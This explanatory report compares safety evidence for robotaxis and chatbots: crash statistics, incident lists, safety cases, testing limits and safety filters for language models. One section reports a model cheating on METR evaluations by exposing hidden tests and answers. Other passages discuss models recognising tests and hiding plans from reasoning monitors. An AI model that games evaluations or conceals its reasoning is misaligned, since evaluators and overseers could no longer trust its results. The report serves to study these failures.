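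Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They found that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before offering them to the public, and would need other methods as well.

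Ten years later, Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles, but largely while carrying paying passengers, so the evidence comes from a service already in use. It is still far from the larger distances. If robotaxis caused 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, they would cause about 115 deaths over 12 billion miles, compared with about 144 for human drivers. Chance alone can easily change such totals by 10 or 20, so even a trial this long would have only about an 80 percent probability of detecting the difference. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 12 billion would take 60 years.

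Waymo's record still puts an upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes. Its count of about 3 serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes is probably between 0 and 3. The table shows the highest true rate consistent with each of these numbers, at 95 percent confidence.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
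| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Against the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo would pass narrowly with no fatal crashes and fail with one. But that rate covers all roads, including freeways. The streets in the IIHS study are a closer match. Human-driven vehicles there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. By that standard, Waymo would pass with one fatal crash but fail with two.

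Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have had about a one in three chance of having none. The mileage is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but not yet enough to show whether they have fewer fatal ones.

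### Can anyone do the same for a chatbot?

The nearest equivalent for chatbots is an estimate that OpenAI published in October 2025. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's finding that 0.15 percent of users in a given week, about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people. Both counts assume the 800 million or so weekly users reported in the IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a total of more than 900 million by February 2026. The same 0.15 percent would now be about 1.35 million people, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of the share.

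The figure is alarming, but it counts people who seem to be in distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI made a similar point when it said that mental ill-health exists in every society. Counting all of these users as harmed by ChatGPT would be like blaming a hospital emergency department for the injuries its patients arrive with.

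The count is also uncertain. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* notes OpenAI's caution that these conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure. Because they are rare, even a small error rate can distort the count. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only one user in 1,000, that would be about 800,000 people a week, two-thirds of the reported 1.2 million. The method would also miss people who hide what they are planning.

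The number of weekly users is a crude measure of exposure, because someone who asks for a recipe counts as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every night. Multiplying the weekly number of users who show signs of distress by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

There is no comparison group. Researchers would need to know what happens to similar people who don't use a chatbot, including how many of them have suicidal thoughts in a given week and how many then harm themselves. Some of those people would talk to a friend or a helpline instead, and others would talk to nobody.

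Suppose 1,200 of the 1.2 million people would have attempted suicide that week without a chatbot. If ChatGPT prevented 300 of those attempts and led 100 other people to attempt suicide, the total would fall to 1,000. If it prevented none and led the same 100 people to attempt suicide, the total would rise to 1,300. OpenAI's estimate would be 0.15 percent in both cases, and lawsuits would probably describe some of the same 100 people.

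Lawsuits address attribution, but only one case at a time. A court might decide that ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death, which would be a serious finding about the product but would not show how many other users it had harmed or helped. Researchers can use crash rates without settling the cause of each crash because they have a comparison group. Without one, they would have to investigate every case, including those nobody complained about.

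Researchers could get better evidence by following people with similar histories who do and don't use chatbots, or by comparing users' health before and after a company changes its model, if the users agreed to share their medical records. OpenAI reported better responses after it introduced new safeguards, according to EMARKETER, but better responses don't show what happened to the people who read them.

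Even if researchers knew how many deaths chatbots cause, whether chatbots rank as safer than driving could depend on how exposure is measured. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users spends ten minutes a week on it, for a total of 7.8 billion hours a year. At Shladover's rate of one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours, that much driving would produce about 2,200 fatal crashes. ChatGPT could therefore cause 2,000 deaths a year and still look slightly safer per hour than driving. But most of those hours would go to uses like recipes and homework, which put almost nobody's life at risk. The risk per hour of talking about suicide could be far higher than the average, just as a robotaxi's risk is higher at a busy junction than on an empty street.

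Deaths are therefore a usable common measure in principle, but for chatbots nobody has a count of deaths caused, a suitable measure of exposure or a comparison group.

### What can a count of "AI incidents" show?

When rates are missing, people often rely on lists of incidents. *Death by AI* (Tuovinen, April 2026) searched three of these lists for fatal or nearly fatal events.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and had about 1,000 entries. The AIAAIC Repository is similar but also accepts incidents that don't involve AI. The OECD's monitor uses AI to pick out incidents from news articles. Tuovinen looked for words such as "death", "fatal" and "suicide" in the first two, added deaths from the third, and sorted the results into five categories:

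- *Robots.* More than 50 incidents, including well over 30 with autonomous vehicles and about 15 with weapons or other military systems.
- *Essential services.* Systems that are supposed to protect people but fail or do the opposite, such as a gunfire detector involved in a police raid in which a teenager died.
- *Hazardous guidance.* Navigation apps that sent people to their deaths, and unsafe advice from generative AI. Most of the advice had not led to any reported harm.
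- *Algorithmic recommendations.* Mostly social media feeds that allegedly influenced people who died by accident or suicide, or who killed others.
- *Conversational agents.* Chatbots in the role of a companion, including two cases in which people suspected that a chatbot had driven someone to suicide.

Robots were by far the largest category, but the total is misleading because, as Tuovinen found, a substantial portion of these incidents involved robots that AI did not control. Industrial robots usually follow conventional programs, and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. In almost all the military cases, a person decided to attack. Most of the vehicle cases involved Teslas, and in many of them it was unclear whether the driver-assistance system was on.

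The death counts in the five categories don't show which form of AI is deadliest, although robots have the highest count and chatbots one of the lowest. The counts aren't adjusted for use, so they could rise if more people bought Teslas, even if each car became safer. They also depend on what people notice and report. A fatal crash usually makes the news and obviously involves a vehicle, whereas a family may never learn that someone had discussed suicide with a chatbot. The lawsuits against OpenAI since then would add to the last category, but some of that increase would come from people looking for cases they had previously missed.

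These totals don't even give a minimum number of deaths that AI has caused, because some entries involve no AI and others rest only on an allegation. Tuovinen calls the findings tentative, and one person did all the sorting.

Official counts have some of the same problems. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 crash reports and ended with 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so a lower total in 2026 than in 2024 could reflect the rule change rather than safer driving.

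Incident lists are still useful, because a single well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible, and several similar ones can show investigators where to look for a common cause. Tuovinen noticed that in three of the chatbot cases the person had reportedly become emotionally attached to the chatbot. This is a good reason to study attachment, though nobody can tell from three cases how often it leads to harm. Of the 84 academic papers on AI, ethics and death that Tuovinen reviewed, 15 discussed machines that inflict harm, such as self-driving cars and weapons, while only 2 were about virtual companions.

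## What does each kind of safety test show?

A company deciding whether to release a product can't wait for injury counts, so it has to rely on tests. Test driving alone is too slow for a robotaxi because serious crashes are rare, so car companies combine several kinds of evidence. Developers of generative models do the same, but passing one of their tests often means something different from passing a car company's test.

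### How a robotaxi company decides that its cars are ready

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) claims to be the first report by a self-driving company to describe its safety process in this much detail. It also concedes that the industry has not agreed on how to decide when a car is ready. Legal permission is a separate step, and the rules vary by place.

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, a search for everything that could cause harm. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo does this. Its engineers look for parts that could break, functions that work as designed but not well enough, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. For each cause, they estimate how likely it is and how bad the worst plausible result would be. If the risk is above a target, they add protection. For example, Waymo (2020) specifies duplicate brake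 and steering actuators so that the car can still stop if one fails.

The next kind of test is simulation, in which Waymo replays recordings of real drives with new software driving. It also simulates what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over, which can show that the driver prevented a crash, even on a quiet street.

In another set of simulations, another road user creates a conflict, and Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's crash record doesn't include that comparison. A simulator can make it without mileage figures because both drivers face the same situations. But the result depends on how realistically the other road users behave. If simulated drivers in a turning lane always turned, the Cruise car that stopped in front of the Prius would have appeared to make the right decision.

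Tests on a closed course check whether real brakes, sensors and backup systems perform as the engineers expect. Waymo then introduces its cars to a new area in stages. People drive them first, then the software drives with a trained operator ready to take over, and finally the software drives without an operator. By September 2020, Waymo's software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them without an operator.

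Before each major release, Waymo managers consider twelve criteria, including predicted crash rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the cars block traffic. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all these risks into one number, so the managers have to weigh them. The managers also decide how to release the software. They can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, update a few cars at a time, or limit how many miles the fleet may drive in each city. Limiting miles limits the expected number of crashes, which is the crash rate times the distance. If the true rate of serious crashes is at most one per million miles, a limit of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number at or below 0.2.

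Waymo discloses what it considers in this review but not the targets its cars have to meet, and the people who approve a release all work for the company. Outsiders can still compare Waymo's claims with the crash record afterwards.

Waymo documents its full reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim is "absence of unreasonable risk" (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle, 2023). Each of the twelve criteria supports that claim, and Waymo has to explain in the safety case why each criterion is reasonable and why its way of checking it is credible.

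Four published standards and specifications cover parts of this work:

- *ISO 26262* requires engineers to identify hazards that faulty electrical or electronic systems could cause, and to apply stricter methods where the risk is greater.
- *ISO 21448* covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as when Cruise's software misjudged the bus.
- *UL 4600* calls for a safety case but does not prescribe a design process or test method.
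- *ISO/PAS 8800* covers the AI components of a car throughout their life, including the data that developers use to train and test them.

### How a developer assesses a generative model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as medical questions with agreed answers, and a method for scoring them. In adversarial testing, people or other models try to provoke a dangerous reply. One success shows that the failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

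Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon. They set a threshold in advance and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies, and says that assessments typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment. Unlike a car in a driving test, a model passes by failing at the task, so testers have to ask whether it was incapable or whether they didn't find the right way to prompt it.

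The thresholds are for very large harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" and "systemic" risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses an influential proposal that defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It points out that some such definitions leave out the psychological harm that a flattering model could do. A dosing schedule that endangers one person would also fall far below the threshold. A developer needs separate tests of health advice to find that sort of failure.

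Developers publish their results in a system card, a report that describes a model's risks and the measures against them. Like Waymo's safety case, it is the company's own account. David Robinson, the lead writer of the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, resigned in 2026, saying that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that their culture was a deeper problem than rules or laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks the card contained clear warnings. If so, a company can publish clear warnings about a model and still release the model.

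Release also happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in a closed environment, use by employees, and use by the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI monitors most use by employees and customers. Waymo similarly progressed from supervised to driverless trips.

The middle stage can expose problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when employees began using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within what users had authorised, according to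 a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers have dealt with the causes of harm they identified | Causes nobody thought of |
| Driving simulation | The software copes with the situations in the simulator | Whether real road users behave that way |
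| Closed course | The hardware works under planned conditions | How the car copes with ordinary traffic |
| Supervised driving | The car copes with a sample of real traffic | Events too rare to appear in the sample |
| Benchmark | The model does well on those tasks | How it does on the tasks people bring |
| Adversarial testing | These testers failed to provoke a dangerous reply | What a more persistent attacker could do |
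| Dangerous-capability test | The model failed at the dangerous task | Whether it could succeed with better prompts or tools |
| Monitoring after release | Few recognisable failures occurred in real use | Harm outside the conversation |

### What do 1,000 good answers show?

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot 1,000 prompts and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. If people use the chatbot 100 million times, that rate would produce 300,000 dangerous answers.

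Even this limit holds only if the 1,000 prompts resemble real use. A robotaxi company can come close to a fair sample by driving on the streets it plans to serve, at the hours it plans to operate. A general-purpose model has no fixed conditions of use. Its developer can sample past conversations, but people may ask for different things once the model improves or reaches new users. A test made up of single questions would also miss a failure that develops over months of conversation, such as the one the Raine family alleges. After its trouble with the long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match both the mix of real tasks and their length.

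A perfectly random sample can also miss a rare but dangerous subject. Suppose one use in 10,000 is a question about how to stop taking a prescription drug. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no such question. Yet 100 million uses would include about 10,000 of them, and the chatbot could answer every one incorrectly without the test revealing the problem.

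If the tester instead wrote 1,000 realistic prompts about stopping prescription drugs and found no dangerous answers, the limit would be 0.3 percent of those 10,000 uses, or 30. But this test would not measure how often answers on other subjects are dangerous. Favarò and colleagues make the same point about cars, arguing that a company needs both overall crash rates and tests of particular situations.

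Joshua Clymer says in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that thinking about safety cases drew his attention to problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur after release. Developers can use software to send far more than 1,000 prompts automatically, but a person or program still has to judge the answers. If another LLM judges them, its mistakes limit what the test can show, however many prompts it covers.

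### Users who want the system to fail

Road users rarely try to make a robotaxi crash, although people can alter signs or attack its software, and Waymo includes cybersecurity among its twelve criteria. Chatbots constantly face hostile users who search for prompts that cause failures, so a failure rate measured on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how often chatbots will fail with these users.

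Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working each time someone tries it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* works is

*P* = 1 − 0.999^*n*

If each attempt to get past a chatbot's safeguards has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Once an attacker finds wording that works reliably, other people can copy it. Testers should therefore report how long they tried, what tools they had and what they found, as well as the share of prompts that failed. Ordinary road miles don't show how well a car withstands deliberate attacks either, so a robotaxi company has to test for those separately.

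### When a model recognises or games the test

In June 2026, METR (2026), the research organisation that later studied the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do software tasks. It uses a "50 percent time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

The model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

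| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI.

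METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A model can look more capable than it is by exploiting a bug to cheat, or safer than it is by recognising a test and behaving better. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, so testers have to take the second possibility seriously.

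A simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is unsafe, and a test catches 90 percent of unsafe models and passes every safe one. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 1 percent:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01

Now suppose that an unsafe model has an 80 percent chance of recognising the test, and always passes when it does. An unsafe model then passes 82 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. More tests of the same kind may not help much, because the model could recognise them too.

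Machines can also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution only during the test. A language model, by contrast, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because it receives them as text, like all its other input. A learned driving system could also learn to exploit flaws in its simulator, which is one reason to check the results on real roads.

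METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating, it might also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Engineers who test brakes don't have this problem, because fewer failures in testing mean the brakes are better.

Developers can make concealment less likely by not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software can search it for plans to cheat. A model penalised for writing such plans may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training against this reasoning.

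### Does the safety case carry over to language models?

The UK nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues at the University of York. In a safety case, engineers state a main claim, list the events that could make it false, explain how they control each one, and attach their evidence. They also record the remaining risk and who accepts it. This structure isn't specific to reactors or cars, so engineers can also use it for a language model.

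Much of the evidence used to show that a car is safe can't be produced for a language model. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance and show that a second actuator works when the first fails. They have no comparable calculation for whether a model will give honest answers.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what might take its place. Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, which should help people to supervise models whose work they can't check directly. The sketch rests on four claims:

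1. The model has become good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest after release.
4. People will use it where some errors are tolerable.

Tests can support the first claim fairly directly. The third concerns distribution shift, a familiar worry. The fourth resembles an operational design domain and would exclude unsupervised advice about stopping epilepsy medicine. The second has no close match in cars, because a robotaxi company has to show that its cars brake in time but doesn't have to infer a trait like honesty from how well they brake. According to the sketch, researchers would have to solve several open problems before the argument could be compelling.

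OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) makes a more practical proposal. It argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

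The proposal covers training because agents can do harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of the measures. Developers would track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which work must stop. They would store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and use monitoring that pauses a model automatically. These guidelines do not cover use by employees or the public, so following them would not make a safety case for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

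Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but doubted that all its measures together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Waymo similarly includes near-collisions in its predicted crash rates.

Feakins and colleagues criticised earlier work on frontier models for relying too much on tests around the time of release and too little on decisions made during development. Engineers test aircraft engines by firing birds into them, but to consider an aircraft safe, they also rely on choices they made throughout its design. For a language model, such choices might include removing information about weapons from its training data. Feakins and colleagues think hazard lists and records of remaining risk can also be used for LLMs, but they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative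 methods to work poorly there.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, is less confident. He explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system they want to show is safe, then state its operational design domain and usually consider only intended use. This approach suits a robotaxi well, but the boundary is much harder to draw around an agent that can use other companies' software, write its own and send messages to other agents. In Long's view, applying safety engineering to advanced AI immediately raises unsettled scientific questions.

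Safety cases can also encourage people to argue for the conclusion they want, since the aim is to show that a system is safe. Waymo and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in that conclusion. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence would help for both companies, though a reviewer of language models would have fewer accepted standards to apply.

A narrower product would be easier to test for safety. A company could limit a chatbot to questions about a few medicines, check its answers against a drug database and pass difficult cases to a pharmacist. The chatbot would then have something like an operational design domain, and tests could sample the questions it was meant to answer. The same LLM offered for any purpose would need a much broader safety argument.

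### What must a fair comparison state?

The seven items below are this report's own synthesis, and no published standard prescribes the list. The table fills them in for a robotaxi and a chatbot that gives medical advice.

| Item | Robotaxi | Chatbot giving medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Carries passengers without a human driver, within a stated operational design domain | Answers questions about symptoms and medicines, for stated users and subjects |
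| Exposure | Driverless miles, by city and type of road | Medical conversations, and how often people act on the advice |
| Comparator | Human drivers on the same streets | What similar people do without it, such as asking a pharmacist, searching the web or doing nothing |
| Severity | Crashes by worst injury, including injuries to people outside the car | Injuries, hospital admissions and deaths, including those from delayed treatment |
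| Time to harm | Often a few seconds | Minutes for an overdose, or weeks for a badly planned withdrawal from a drug |
| Hostile users | Occasional attempts to trick sensors or attack software, tested separately | Repeated attempts to get around refusals, tested separately |
| Chance to intervene | Almost none for a person during an emergency, so automatic checks must act | Often some, if the user or a doctor has reason to doubt the answer and time to check it |

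The claim "Robotaxis are safer than chatbots" leaves out all seven. A more specific claim would be that one company's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same streets, and Waymo has published figures to support that. The matching claim for a chatbot might be that people who ask it how to stop a medicine end up in hospital less often than similar people who ask a pharmacist. To test that, researchers would have to follow both groups for several weeks, because some of the harm would not appear right away.

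## What changes when a generative model controls a machine or a computer?

Developers now use generative models to move robot arms, plan a car's path and operate software. A generative model that does this repeatedly, with fresh measurements each time, is also part of a control system. Its output may still be a string of tokens, but motors or computers carry it out.

### How tokens become movements

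*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robots into four stages. The industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s followed hand-written rules. Engineers then added learned parts, for instance to recognise objects, and later trained whole systems to turn sensor readings into actions. In the current stage, large models that handle language and images do the high-level reasoning.

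Some of these models also produce the movements. A *robot foundation model* takes camera images and an instruction and generates commands for a robot's motors. OpenVLA, an open model that Ma and colleagues give as an example, works roughly like this:

1. A vision network divides a camera image into patches and describes each one in numbers that an LLM can process alongside words.
2. The LLM receives these numbers together with an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate".
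3. It generates seven tokens. Three are for moving the robot's hand, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing the gripper.
4. Software converts each token into one of 256 settings. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way in one step, neighbouring settings are about 0.4 mm apart.
5. An ordinary controller drives the motors, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

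Developers train the model on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person at the controls. The correct token is the recorded movement, and the penalty for a wrong guess is −log *p*, as it is for text. The procedure doesn't calculate how hard the robot's hand will press or whether somebody is in the way.

Driving companies can use the same idea to predict traffic. A model can treat short movements as tokens and build a path one movement at a time. If it is run several times, it might produce one future in which an oncoming car turns, another in which it goes straight and a third in which it brakes. The planner can then look for a path that is safe in all three.

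Bajcsy and Fisac also list traffic simulation among the uses of generative models. In a replayed recording, the other cars repeat their recorded movements even if the software under test brakes earlier than the original driver did. Generated road users can react to the software, though they may behave too much like the average driver.

A software agent can be in a feedback loop without controlling a physical machine. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shopping site where an agent receives each page as 500 to 900 tokens of text. When the agent removes an item from the cart, the site updates the total, and the new page becomes the agent's next input.

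### A conversation as a feedback loop

As Bajcsy and Fisac argue, a chatbot that only talks is in a loop as well. Their equation for the state of the world, *s*, is one part of a larger model with three states:

- *s*, the state of the world, such as which bowls are in the kitchen.
- *z*_H, the person's beliefs and intentions.
- *z*_AI, the AI system's internal picture of the situation. For a chatbot, this could be the numbers an LLM computes from the conversation so far.

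All three change at every step, depending on what the AI system does (*a*_AI) and what the person does (*a*_H). The person also sees things outside the conversation. The AI system has direct access only to *z*_AI, and it updates this using both actions and anything new it observes, *o*_AI:

*z*_AI(*t*+1) = *f*_AI( *z*_AI(*t*), *a*_AI(*t*), *a*_H(*t*), *o*_AI(*t*) )

The constraints are defined by a *failure set*, which contains every state in which a critical need goes unmet, for example because the person is injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed. Unlike a car, which can detect a collision, a chatbot may not detect that it has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore use an inferred failure set, *F*, which contains the AI system's internal states in which it infers that harm may have occurred.

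Designers must also define an operational design domain for human behaviour, which sets out what the person might do. They can allow for every possible action or exclude some, such as deliberately doing something the person knows to be harmful.

The *safe set* contains the states from which the AI system can still keep out of *F* whatever the person does within those limits. To calculate it, Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a game. The AI system picks its best strategy, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst behaviour the designers allow. If ℓ(*z*) measures how far state *z* is from failure, the value of the game is the closest the two come to failure:

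*V*(*z*) = max over AI strategies, min over allowed human behaviour, min over time, of ℓ

If *V* is zero or more, the state is in the safe set. If *V* is negative, the AI system isn't guaranteed to avoid failure, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

A system that always played this game would be very cautious and not much use. Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter that lets the system get on with its task and steps in only when it must. The filter has three parts:

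- a *fallback*, which is a strategy that pursues safety alone;
- a *monitor*, which checks whether the fallback would still work after the action the system wants to take;
- an *intervention rule*, which allows the action if it passes and replaces it if it doesn't.

A system that starts in a state the monitor correctly judges safe will provably never enter *F*, as long as the person stays within the allowed behaviour and the system's model of how the situation develops is right.

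### The car and the bowl

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) on a highway, with stopped traffic 70 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs *v*²/(2*a*), or about 64.3 metres, to stop. If it brakes now, it will stop 5.7 metres short of the traffic, so *V* is 5.7.

Suppose the driving software requests to keep the car's speed. In one pass of a 0.1-second loop, the car travels 3 metres. From 67 metres away it could still stop with 2.7 metres to spare, so the monitor allows the request. On the next pass the software makes the same request. That would leave 64 metres, and the car would hit the traffic even with full braking, so the filter brakes instead. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next tenth of a second would have allowed the second request, because the nearest car was still 67 metres away.

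The chatbot helping a child prepare food has the same problem. Suppose the kitchen has a ceramic bowl and a metal one, and the chatbot is about to recommend a bowl for the microwave without saying which kind. The imaginary opponent chooses metal, so the answer fails the check, and the filter replaces it with one that specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

That answer passes only if designers assume the child knows what "microwave-safe" means and will follow the advice. If they allow for a child who doesn't know the term, the chatbot has to explain how to recognise metal, tell the child to ask an adult or suggest a cold meal. If they allow for a child who ignores everything the chatbot writes, no answer passes. Once the child has started the microwave and stopped reading, the chatbot is in the same position as a car 60 metres from the traffic.

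Bajcsy and Fisac tried part of this on GPT-4. They showed it a conversation in which a chatbot tells a child to cover a bowl of popcorn with a plate and microwave it for four minutes, and asked whether the child might have come to harm. GPT-4 replied that the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal. The model could recognise the hazard when asked about it, but a filter has to consider the question before the chatbot replies.

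### What takes the place of physics?

Engineers can calculate the braking distance that the car's filter relies on, but nobody has an equation for what a child will do after reading a sentence. Bajcsy and Fisac would use a learned model in place of an equation, and they concede that this will probably limit developers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Researchers who have since built filters for language models have mostly chosen to predict something easier than a person's behavior.

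One choice is the language model itself. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat each new token as a step along a path through the model's internal states. Their monitor estimates whether the path will lead to offensive text. If so, a filter slightly changes the internal state to steer the model away from it. In tests on five open models, they report that the monitor gave earlier and more accurate warnings than two rival methods.

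The method assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, although many chatbots pick partly at random. A classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, both defined the failure set and judged whether the final answers were safe. The filter could therefore score well by learning the classifier's mistakes. Because the classifier looks for offensive language, a polite but dangerous plan for stopping epilepsy medicine would probably pass.

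*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) borrows the *control barrier function*, a number that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, it could be the distance to the traffic minus the braking distance. The filter changes an action only as much as needed to keep the number from falling too fast as it approaches zero. For a language model, *BarrierSteer* learns the function from examples of safe and unsafe answers, then adjusts the model's internal state as it writes.

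The share of harmful answers from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, fell from 22.77 to 0.86 percent when filters for 14 categories of risk were combined. A separate experiment on the same model tested how well a filter withstands attackers and what drawbacks it has.

| Share of cases on Qwen2-1.5B | No filter | Gentle filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks that succeed | 23.9% | 0.7% | 0% |
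| Attacks adapted to the defence that succeed | 62.0% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 27.6% | 29.4% | 76.9% |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 55.7% | 55.7% | 37.8% |
| Maths problems solved | 24.9% | 13.0% | 7.3% |

The strong filter blocked nearly every attack but refused about three-quarters of harmless requests. Even the milder filter halved the model's maths score, although three larger models lost less than two percentage points. The success rate of adapted attacks fell from 72 to 1.6 percent on Llama2-7B, but only from 70 to 53 percent on Gemma-2-9B.

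Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned function captures what people mean by safe, and that the guarantee covers the model's internal states, not strictly the text. Neither of these filters includes the reader, so they control how an answer is written but not what happens as a result.

Pandya and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, used simulators to get closer to the original proposal. They trained a small LLM to predict whether an agent's actions would later lead to failure and to choose safer ones. In the first test, the model received a description of a car's position and nearby obstacles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight.

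With this filter steering, 77.3 percent of drives reached the goal safely, compared with 85.2 percent for a filter with direct access to the simulator's true state. General models asked to act as filters did much worse, at 39.5 percent for GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 31.7 percent for GPT-4o. Developers have since released far stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence of what a general model could do now.

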